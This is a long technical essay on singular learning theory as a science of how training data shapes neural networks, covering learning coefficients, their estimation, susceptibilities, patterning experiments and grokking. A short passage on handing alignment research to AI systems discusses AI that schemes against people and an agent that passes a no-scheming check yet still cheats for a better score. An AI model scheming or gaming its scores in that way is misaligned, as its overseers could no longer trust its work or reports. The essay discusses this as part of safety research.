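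Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making models more capable. They reply that engineers developed the steam engine mostly by tinkering, but as they pushed it to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is fair, but steam engineers could learn from their accidents. If the first serious AI accident might leave no chance to learn from it, the theory has to come earlier than it did for steam. The second objection is that networks are too complicated to understand. They reply that simple techniques have already found interpretable structure in large language models, though they admit that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

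### Four kinds of structure

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) propose a way to explain the steps between data and behavior. They distinguish four kinds of structure: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the stages of training, and the algorithm in the finished network. They suggest that parts of each correspond to parts of the others. For instance, a network trained on text with nested brackets might learn to match them at a particular stage of training, using a particular group of components, while the geometry around those components changes. They describe their work, which covers small language models with two layers, as a beginning.

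Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues arrange the four kinds of structure in a causal chain that ends in behavior. Some links are much better established than others.

| Link | Established | Still a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Data to loss landscape | The loss is an average over the data, so different data gives a different landscape | Researchers can work out which pattern in the data produced which feature of the landscape |
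| Loss landscape to course of training | Theorems show how a Bayesian learner moves from simple solutions to accurate ones as its data grows | Gradient descent moves in a similar way as training goes on |
| Course of training to final algorithm | In small models, components that do the same kind of job also develop alike | The same holds in large models, so that their development reveals their algorithms |
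| Final algorithm to new behavior | The parameters fix every output | A short description of the algorithm predicts the outputs that matter |

The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is especially important because most results in singular learning theory are about Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call the match between the two "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", although they successfully relied on it to change which of two algorithms small networks learned. The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar point about the whole field in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, writing that no concise theory predicts large-scale events in training, such as sudden jumps in ability, from the small updates that produce them.

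### One example from data to behavior

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment simple enough to follow from start to finish. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to work out numerical rules from examples. Each training sequence had 16 pairs of an input x, which was a list of eight random numbers, and an output y, which was a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The eight weights were the hidden rule and stayed the same throughout a sequence. The network had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Carroll and colleagues varied the number of different rules in the training data from 1 to 32,768, and also used an unlimited supply.

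A network can do this task well in two ways. It can memorize the training rules, check how well each fits the pairs so far, and average them with most of the weight on the best fit. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the pairs alone, pulling its estimate slightly toward zero.

A simpler version with one number shows the difference. Suppose the training data contains only the rules y = x and y = 3x, and a new sequence follows y = 5x, starting with x = 1, y = 5. A network that has memorized the rules puts nearly all the weight on 3 and keeps predicting 3x however many pairs it sees. Ridge regression, at the noise level of the experiment, estimates the multiplier as 5 ÷ 1.125, or about 4.4, and gets closer to 5 as it sees more pairs.

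In this experiment, the relevant pattern in the data is the number of rules, which changes the loss landscape in two ways. With more rules, memorizing has less of an accuracy advantage over ridge regression, because a large collection of rules resembles the full range of possible ones. Memorizing also becomes more complex, because the network has more to store. Carroll and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient and found that memorizing was simpler than ridge regression with few rules and more complex with more.

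The same pattern appeared during training. With very few rules, the networks memorized them from the start. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression, and their error on unfamiliar rules fell. Then they shifted toward memorizing, and this error rose again. The Bayesian theory predicts this order when one solution is simpler and the other is more accurate. With 362 rules or more, the networks learned ridge regression and kept using it. As a result, a network fully trained on 128 rules handles a new rule worse than one fully trained on 362.

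The experiment supports the chain as a whole but leaves two gaps. In the Bayesian theory, a learner should always switch to memorizing eventually, because memorizing is always slightly more accurate, yet the networks with 362 or more rules never switched. Carroll and colleagues don't know whether these networks were too small, needed more training, or showed a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. They also identified the algorithms mainly from the networks' behavior on familiar kinds of data. They did not show that either algorithm was running inside a network, and the argument about alignment requires that kind of knowledge.

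### What the networks might build

The main objection to the 2023 argument came from a reader guessing at how supporters of agent foundations would respond. In this objection, human values have to survive when a trained transformer replaces humans as the smartest beings, and again when a system the transformer built replaces it. That system could be a search program written line by line, a transformer trained by the learning rule of the human brain, or thousands of simulated people wired together. Laws about gradient descent might not apply to any of these. And if people can't stop progress before the first change, stopping it before the second would be just as hard.

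The best answer is that people don't have to solve the second problem themselves. They need to align only one generation of AI that is good enough at alignment research. That generation can then align a slightly more capable one, which aligns the next. If the first generation consists of neural networks, a theory of neural networks covers the only step people must take on their own. An aligned network could also refuse to build a successor it had no reason to trust.

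This answer is only partial, because the handover requires a lot of the AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says they must not be scheming against people, and must be aligned and effective enough to align the next generation, buy more time for that work, and make good strategic decisions. It would be safest to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than this requires. Errors can also compound over successive handovers. If each handover had an independent 95 percent chance of preserving alignment, ten in a row would succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

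*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which developers confirm that their AI agents are not scheming, use them to build safety cases for each new generation, and hand over the research once the agents outperform humans at it. It argues that the plan could still end in catastrophe. The paper's definition of scheming is narrow enough that an agent could pass the check and still sometimes cheat to get a better score.

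People would also have to judge the research that the AI systems produced. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is optimistic about this for experimental work, because humanity has a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual work is harder to check, because often people can only evaluate it by thinking about it. The question of when to trust a successor with a completely different design, which MIRI called Vingean reflection, is largely conceptual. Handing this research to AI systems therefore postpones the problem that agent foundations researchers set out to solve, and people still have to check the answer. Studying networks first is reasonable if the first powerful systems are networks, but the objection still applies to whatever comes after them.

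### Which goals, and what they look like inside a network

A theory of training doesn't determine which goals an AI system should have. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as making sure that a system is trying to do what a human wants, and they explicitly leave aside whose purposes should guide it. The 2023 argument included a similar concession, that the science of neural networks can't help anyone construct an ideal utility function for an AI to maximize. Soares gives the choice of goals a lower priority because he thinks aiming a powerful system at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it.

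Carroll and colleagues also had formulas for both algorithms before they trained any networks, so they knew what to look for. Developers who want an honest model have examples of honest answers, but no comparable formula for honesty. Even with a complete theory of how data shapes a network, somebody would have to specify the internal structure needed before developers could work out how to produce it.

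## How singular learning theory measures a loss landscape

The maze network with two parameters had zero training loss at every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Many standard theorems in statistics assume that a model has a single best setting of its parameters, so they don't apply to a model with a line of them. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to cover such models. It measures the volume of parameter settings whose loss is close to the minimum, and uses this to derive which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers and how well that learner predicts new data.

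### Why networks are singular

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings give different predictions and a small step in any direction changes the predictions at a rate above zero. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. For example, many networks use neurons with the nonlinearity ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying all the parameters that feed into such a neuron by a positive number, and dividing those that carry its output onward by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a curve of settings computes the same function. If the outgoing parameters are all zero, the incoming ones can take any values without changing the network's output.

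Nearly every setting of a ReLU network has this scaling freedom, so on its own it would be a technicality. Daniel Murfet told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the theory is interesting because different solutions have different amounts of freedom. Suppose a model has ten parameters. Near its best solution, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, so moving the parameters in any direction raises it. Near another solution, with a slightly higher loss, it looks like a sum of only eight squares. Two parameters are free there, and the equally good settings form a plane. The second solution is less accurate, but only eight of its parameters have to be right. A Bayesian learner has to trade accuracy against this freedom, and the learning coefficient λ measures the freedom.

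### Defining λ by volume

Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at parameter setting w exceeds its minimum, with the loss averaged over the full data distribution and not only the training examples. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of all settings with K(w) ≤ ε. The learning coefficient describes how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero.

The simplest case has one parameter w between −1 and 1, with K = w². The settings within tolerance run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). The exponent, 1/2, is λ. If K is a sum of d squares, the settings within tolerance form a ball of radius √ε in d dimensions. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Every regular model looks like this near its best setting, apart from some stretching, which is why classical statistics measures complexity by half the number of parameters.

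Now take two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, with K = a²b². K is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The condition a²b² ≤ ε means that |ab| ≤ √ε. Write t for √ε and start with the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive.

1. If a is at most t, every b from 0 to 1 is within tolerance. This strip has area t.
2. If a is greater than t, b can go up to t/a. Integrating t/a from a = t to a = 1 gives an area of t ln(1/t), where ln is the natural logarithm.
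3. The four quarters are alike, so V(ε) = 4t + 4t ln(1/t) = 4√ε + 2√ε ln(1/ε).

The exponent is 1/2 again, even though there are now two parameters. The extra logarithm comes from the long arms of the cross, which get wider toward the center. When the tolerance drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the area within tolerance falls from 1.32 to 0.22, a factor of about six. For the regular loss a² + b², the area falls by a factor of 100, from 0.03 to 0.0003.

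Watanabe proved that under broad conditions the volume always has the same form for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that counts the logarithms. If m is 1 there are none.

| K | Settings where K is zero | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | A point | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | A point | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | A point | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b − 1)² | A line | 1/2 | 1 |
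| a²b² | Two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 |

The fourth row is the maze network, whose λ depends on the training data. If a few of the doors in training were blue, the loss would gain a term proportional to (w₁ − 1)². The only best setting would then be w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and λ would rise from 1/2 to 1.

Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition to a small ball around one solution, which must be a local minimum of the loss. The resulting local learning coefficient, λ, is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved. Unlike curvature, it doesn't depend on the units used for the parameters. Measuring w in units ten times as large turns w² into 100w², a much steeper curve, but the exponent is still 1/2.

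A solution with a small λ is simple only relative to a given network. Lau and colleagues illustrated this, partly in response to a critic, Joar Skalse, with a model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1. Its output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the output differs from the lookup table by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, the squared error relative to the simple function grows as (1 − w)², so λ is 1/2. By this measure, the lookup table is simpler than the simple function. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and think it possible that λ corresponds to a more general kind of simplicity in real neural networks, but nobody has shown that it does.

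### Free energy and generalization

Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting w of a network's parameters (its probability before any data) by the probability that w gives to the n training examples. This second factor equals e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct answer. The weight of a region of settings is the sum of these products over the region, and its free energy F is minus the logarithm of that weight. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

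A rough calculation shows how λ enters. If a setting's loss is above the minimum by K, its weight is multiplied by about e^(−nK). This factor is close to 1 if K is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 if K is much larger. The total weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of settings with K below 1/n, where L is now the loss at the best setting. By the volume formula, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ) if m is 1. Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives nL + λ ln n. Watanabe proved this rigorously, including the smaller terms.

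| | Regular model with d parameters | Singular model |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy, to leading order | nL + (d/2) ln n | nL + λ ln n |
| Next term | A bounded amount | −(m − 1) ln ln n, then a bounded amount |
| Expected generalization error | d/(2n) | λ/n |

The last row is about prediction. When the learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability, its generalization error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true probabilities and the averaged ones. For large n, the expected error is about λ/n. A regular model with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples would have an expected error of 0.05. A singular model with the same number of parameters and examples but a λ of 50 would have 0.005. Counting parameters can therefore greatly overstate a network's expected error.

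Both results require the training examples to be independent draws from one fixed source, and the prior to be positive around the best settings. The loss must be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning a power series describes it near every point. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it breaks this condition as stated, although Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient and not always necessary. Another condition, called relatively finite variance, requires among other things that all the best settings make the same predictions. This condition holds if some setting of the network matches the true source exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The result about generalization applies only to new examples from the same source. Both formulas describe what happens as n grows without limit, so the terms they leave out could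 matter at any actual n.

### A phase transition in numbers

As Levine notes, the formula also applies to a neighborhood of a single solution, with its own local coefficient, so we can use it to compare two solutions. Suppose region A contains a simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5. Region B contains a more complex but more accurate solution, with a loss of 0.05 and λ = 20.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A: 0.10n + 5 ln n | Free energy of B: 0.05n + 20 ln n | Preferred region |
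|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 34.5 = 134.5 | 50 + 138.2 = 188.2 | A |
| 2,325 | 232.5 + 38.8 = 271.3 | 116.3 + 155.0 = 271.3 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 46.1 = 1,046.1 | 500 + 184.2 = 684.2 | B |

The two are equal when 0.05n = 15 ln n, which gives n ≈ 2,325. B's better accuracy makes up for its complexity only with more examples than this, because the accuracy term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows in proportion to ln n.

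The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. The odds go from nearly 80 to 1 in favor of A at 2,225 examples to nearly 80 to 1 in favor of B at 2,425. In singular learning theory, this shift of the posterior is a phase transition. Its location depends on the bounded terms that the formula leaves out. If these terms differed by 5 between the two regions, the switch would move by about 115 examples.

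When two solutions have the same loss, no such switch occurs. If A and B both had a loss of 0.05, A's free energy would be lower by 15 ln n, a gap that grows with more data. Wang and Murfet call this preference for the smaller λ "internal model selection". So more data leads a Bayesian learner toward a more complex solution only if that solution is more accurate.

### Estimating λ around a trained network

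Nobody can measure the volume V(ε) directly when a network has millions of parameters, and the exact algebraic method is intractable for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by disturbing a trained network at random and measuring how much its loss rises. The disturbances have to follow a particular distribution, in which a setting w has probability proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

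where w* is the trained solution and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from it. The first term favors settings with low loss. Its strength is nβ, with β set to 1/ln n. The second term keeps the samples near w*, and γ sets how strongly.

If we ignore the second term and the loss rises as ½μu² along some direction u, where μ is the curvature, then the samples spread out along u with variance 1/(nβμ). The loss therefore rises by 1/(2nβ) on average. This average doesn't depend on the curvature, because samples spread further in directions where the loss is flatter. Multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2 for each such direction. A direction in which the loss never changes contributes 0, and one in which it rises as u⁴ contributes 1/4. The method works because these contributions are the same as in the volume definition.

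In practice the estimate takes five steps:

1. Train the network and record its loss at w*.
2. Starting from w*, compute the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples.
3. Move the parameters slightly downhill, pull them slightly back toward w*, and add random noise to each one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times. Discard the early samples, and average the loss over the rest.
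5. Subtract the loss at w* from this average and multiply the difference by nβ, which equals n/ln n.

With 10,000 examples, n/ln n is about 1,086. If the trained loss is 0.0500 and the average loss over the samples is 0.0684, the estimate is 0.0184 × 1,086, or about 20, which is what region B should give.

The repeated moves in steps 2 to 4 are called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They amount to ordinary training with added noise and a pull toward the starting point, so the method is practical even for large networks, although several choices can change the result.

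The pull γ is one of them. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the exact formula for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature μ contributes ½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ) instead of ½. With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 1 contributes almost 0.5, but one with curvature 0.001 contributes only 0.26. If γ is 100, these contributions fall to 0.46 and 0.005. A strong pull therefore removes most of the contribution from flatter directions, while a weak one lets the samples leave the region they should describe. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull, not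 the loss.

Lau and colleagues report that the estimate is too low if the sampler's steps are too small or too few, because the samples never spread out fully. If the steps are too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the calculation diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and in their main experiments they kept only the last 10 percent of samples.

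The starting point can make the estimate negative, although λ itself never is. Suppose the loss is ½(u − 0.1)² and training stopped at u = 0, just short of the minimum. The sampled settings then have lower loss on average than the trained one. With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, the formula from Ji and colleagues gives about −4.9, while the true coefficient is 0.5.

The logarithms in the volume formula cause an error in estimates of λ that shrinks very slowly with more data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, show that the estimate is too low by about (m − 1)/ln(nβ). For the cross-shaped loss a²b² and 10,000 examples, the estimate is more than 0.1 below the true value of 0.5. They suggest repeating the estimate at several values of β and extrapolating. They also estimated λ for one trained model many times, changing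 only γ and the step size, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they were made with the same settings.

Researchers often apply the method to one part of a network while holding the rest fixed, but the coefficients of the parts don't add up to the coefficient of the whole. Ji and colleagues give two examples. The loss (u + v)² has a coefficient of 1/2 for u alone, 1/2 for v alone, and 1/2 for both together, because it depends only on their sum. At the center of the cross, the loss u²v² has a coefficient of 1/2 for both parameters together but 0 for each alone, because changing one while the other stays at 0 doesn't change the loss.

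The main check on the method comes from deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinearity. Miki Aoyagi worked out their true learning coefficients, and Lau and colleagues' estimates were close to those values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true values for language models. Murfet told Filan that the absolute estimates for these models are most likely wrong, and that researchers have more confidence in how the estimates change during training.

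Theory supports only part of the method. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite a theorem by Watanabe that the estimate's average error goes to zero as n grows, if the samples come from exactly the right distribution within a bounded region. The practical method replaces the boundary with the pull γ, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ. The method also relies on SGLD to sample from the right distribution. Existing proofs that SGLD does this assume that the slope of the loss doesn't grow too fast away from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate this assumption, so the method's success on these networks is still unexplained.

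### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems don't cover stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also influences what SGD learns, but they have no proof.

In the maze network, a Bayesian learner with an even prior keeps every point on the line of solutions, whereas gradient descent ends at the one determined by its starting values. The noise in SGD doesn't change this, because every red door pushes both parameters by the same amount. Cullen and colleagues describe conditions under which SGD behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior, but the simplest version assumes equal noise in every direction, and this network has no noise along the line.

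In the example with regions A and B, the posterior shifts because the learner sees more examples, but a network can change abruptly while training on a fixed set of examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore separate the question of which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer from the question of when SGD moves to it.

One cautious approach uses the theory only to describe where a network is in the loss landscape, not to explain how it got there. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does this by treating the neighborhood of each point along the training path as its own small Bayesian model. Researchers can then measure a local learning coefficient at any stage of training, but experiments have to show whether it is useful for understanding the network.

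Even perfect Bayesian learning would not solve the separate problem of behavior out of distribution. The theory measures loss on the training distribution. In the maze example, the door detector and the red-thing detector have the same loss and the same local learning coefficient, λ = 1/2, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either. If a shortcut had the same loss as the intended solution but a smaller λ, a Bayesian learner would increasingly favor the shortcut as it saw more training data.

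## What tests on trained networks have shown about singular learning theory

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient λ of almost any network, so an estimate alone doesn't test singular learning theory. A test needs a prediction that could have failed, preferably one made before researchers saw the result. The best evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers used the theory to choose training data and thereby changed which algorithm a network learned.

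### Stages of learning in small networks

The first tests used very small networks. At a hackathon in 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob trained networks on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number p as hours do on a clock. In the networks that generalized, λ grew linearly with p. That year, Chen and colleagues studied a toy model of superposition, a network that squeezes several inputs through two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions look like regular polygons. Chen and colleagues worked out how a Bayesian learner should move between polygons as it sees more data, then found that gradient descent passed through the same polygons, moving toward lower loss and higher complexity.

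In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues measured λ over 50,000 training steps of a language model with 3 million parameters. They divided the training into five stages and matched these to patterns in text, such as common word pairs and, later, repeated sequences. Some boundaries between stages were visible in λ but not in the loss. Wang and colleagues then measured λ separately for each of the model's 16 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and found that the heads developed different functions. Timaeus describes these results as verifying basic predictions of the theory. That description is fair for the broad prediction that networks learn in stages, which was made before these experiments. But the theory did not include predictions of what the stages would be or when they would begin, so matching them to particular patterns in text is an explanation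 after the fact.

### Mapping what a network has learned

More recent methods disturb a trained network's parameters as estimates of λ do, but record the loss on each input separately. If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together, the network probably relies on the same parameters for both. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) measures the similarity of two inputs by the covariance of their losses across many disturbed copies of the network.

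The theory makes a clear prediction for a network that does two tasks with two separate sets of parameters, u and v. The total loss is then A(u) + B(v), and the probability of a disturbance is proportional to

e^(−βA(u)) × e^(−βB(v))

multiplied by a similar product for the pull toward the trained solution. Since u and v appear in separate factors, they vary independently, and the covariance between an input from one task and an input from the other is zero.

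Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer they had trained to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97. They used different symbols for the two tasks to encourage separate mechanisms. Over 10,000 inputs, the covariances between tasks stayed close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. A map based on the covariances had one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. The result matches the prediction, but nobody has confirmed that the network used separate parameters for the two tasks.

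They also applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and grouped dogs, primates and birds within the animals. These groupings agreed well with WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of concepts. Earlier in training, the map showed only the broad divisions. This work was exploratory and did not test a specific prediction.

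A related measure, the susceptibility, connects a component of the network to a single piece of training data. It is the rate at which the average loss from disturbing that component would change if the training data contained slightly more of one token (a word or part of a word) in one context. Researchers can calculate it without retraining the network. They disturb only that component, calculate the covariance between the overall loss and the token's loss relative to the average, and reverse the sign.

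Each token therefore gets a list of susceptibilities, one per component. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues computed 780,000 such lists for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. The lists formed clusters for hundreds of patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Wang and Murfet report that about half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders had found in a model five times as large. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into recurring parts and don't use singular learning theory, so the agreement is good evidence that many of the patterns are real.

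In April 2026 Timaeus extended this work to Pythia-1.4B, a network with 1.4 billion parameters. Levine describes the result as tens of thousands of "candidate structures". They are candidates because a cluster shows only that its tokens respond alike when the parameters change. To show that the network processes those tokens with a particular mechanism, researchers have to alter the mechanism and check whether the network's behavior changes.

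### Choosing data to change what a network learns

Susceptibilities can also be used in reverse. Let dh be a small change in the mix of training data, and let χ be the table of susceptibilities. The resulting change in the network's measured structure is approximately

dμ = χ dh

Researchers can choose the change in structure they want and solve this equation for the smallest change in data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

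Wang and Murfet's first experiment was on the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated text. If a passage contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit uses the earlier phrase to predict "cat". They used the same 3-million-parameter architecture as Hoogland and colleagues. They used the susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely connected to the circuit, then trained new models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each setting.

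With a weight of 0, the circuit hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier than usual. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet had predicted the directions of these effects. But the chosen tokens were largely ones that repeat earlier text, so anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that ignoring them would prevent it from forming. The theory contributed a way to find these tokens from measurements of the network.

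The second experiment was a harder test. Li and colleagues had trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses, such as (()()). The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested, such as ))((, so a network could get every training example right with either of two rules. The Nested rule checks the nesting, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the two totals. The omitted sequences show which rule a network learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

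Since both rules reach zero training loss, a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the smaller λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find which sequences would raise λ for each rule. To favor Nested, a simplified version of their calculation weights each sequence by its effect on Equal-Count's λ minus its effect on Nested's. For example, a sequence that raises Equal-Count's λ by 3 and Nested's by 1 gets a weight of 2, so adding more of it should favor Nested.

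Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind. Both kinds are incorrect under either rule, so adding them to the training data gives no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Predicted effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
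|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested sequences | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With more almost equal sequences | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means the networks learned Equal-Count. The almost nested sequences led all 100 networks to learn Equal-Count, as predicted and for the predicted reason. This is impressive because one could reasonably have guessed that near misses would instead teach a network to check nesting more carefully. The almost equal sequences moved the networks toward Nested, as intended, but λ changed in a way that Wang and Murfet had not predicted. They suggest that the equation, which is exact only for tiny changes in the data, may not have held for changes as large as theirs.

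This is the strongest result in favor of the theory, since it connects λ to which rule networks learned under ordinary gradient descent. But Wang and Murfet could measure the susceptibilities only because they already had trained networks that used each rule. Developers who want to prevent a harmful behavior that has not yet appeared would have no examples of it to measure.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Researchers at OpenAI first reported it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

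Singular learning theory suggests an explanation. A network might first memorize the training examples and later move to a general solution that has a similar training loss but a smaller λ. Cullen and colleagues studied this in networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. For a typical general solution to addition modulo p, with K hidden neurons, they derived

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

They then trained networks with various values of p and K and found that the final λ grew linearly with both, as the formula predicts. However, this barely distinguishes the formula from ordinary parameter counting. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, while parameter counting gives 81,408, half of the network's 162,816 parameters.

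The formulas also don't imply that λ will fall. For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues derived an upper limit on λ of ½pK. In the same network this is 27,136, about a third of the value for the general solution. The comparison is uneven because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower λ. But to get below the memorizing limit, the general solution would have to use no more than 343 of the 1,024 neurons.

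The measurements fit the explanation better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained this network from 100 random starting points. On average, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, even though λ was estimated only from the training examples. A standard measure of curvature followed almost the same path until the end of grokking, then rose while λ kept falling. So λ added information about the later part of training, but curvature would have tracked the transition itself nearly as well.

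Nobody has used free energy to predict the length of the delay with any precision. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a hypothesis borrowed from chemistry, that the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 grokked. The trend was in the expected direction, but free energy explained little of the variation. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, so the test was inconclusive. The hypothesis is not a theorem of singular learning theory, so these results don't refute the theory, but it still lacks an explanation of timing.

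A more successful prediction came from a related geometric idea that doesn't involve λ. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, compare the parameter settings that have low loss on the training examples with those that have low loss on the validation examples, which are held back for checking. In their account, a network groks if it first reaches settings with low loss on only the training examples and later reaches settings with low loss on both. They reasoned that dividing the same data differently could make the settings with low loss on both unreachable.

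In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on addition modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 sums as training data. The network grokked when the sums were split at random. When a + b and b + a were always kept on the same side of the split, with nothing else changed, it failed to generalize in all ten runs, each with a different random seed. Grokking gradually returned as the share of pairs kept together was lowered toward 70 percent.

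The result also has a simpler explanation. A random half of the sums includes about 75 percent of the pairs of different numbers in at least one order. If both orders are kept together, the training data covers only 50 percent of the pairs. Tian and colleagues similarly say that the new division leaves the network with less effective information. The result therefore confirms the prediction, but it doesn't show that the geometric account is better than one based only on the amount of information.

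It also suggests measuring λ in networks that never grok. Tian and colleagues found that two supposed signs of grokking, sudden spikes in the training loss and the growth of certain wave-like patterns in the network, also appeared to some extent in the networks that never grokked. If λ also rose and fell in those networks, it would not be a reliable sign of grokking either.

### Independent tests of the measurements

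The largest independent test used the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, first worked out how the model matches nested brackets, by the standard method of switching off components and recording how its predictions change. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as part of the circuit that matches brackets. They then measured the geometry at 154 points in training to see whether a component's importance and geometry changed together.

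At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated λ correlated moderately (0.64) with their ranking by the effect of switching them off. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of switching it off. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's effect with the median effect over all components, so most of the agreement during training came from a trend shared across the model.

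An estimate closer to λ, which is roughly the number of directions the data constrains, was more specific to each component. Changes in this estimate had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. The circuit's components became more important mainly by having a stronger effect in directions that the data already constrained, which doesn't change the number of constrained directions.

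The geometry also did not reflect interactions between components. The eight attention heads in the first layer do overlapping work, so switching them all off has a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the heads' summed curvature tracked changes in their summed individual effects (correlation 0.71) but not changes in their joint effect (correlation 0.03).

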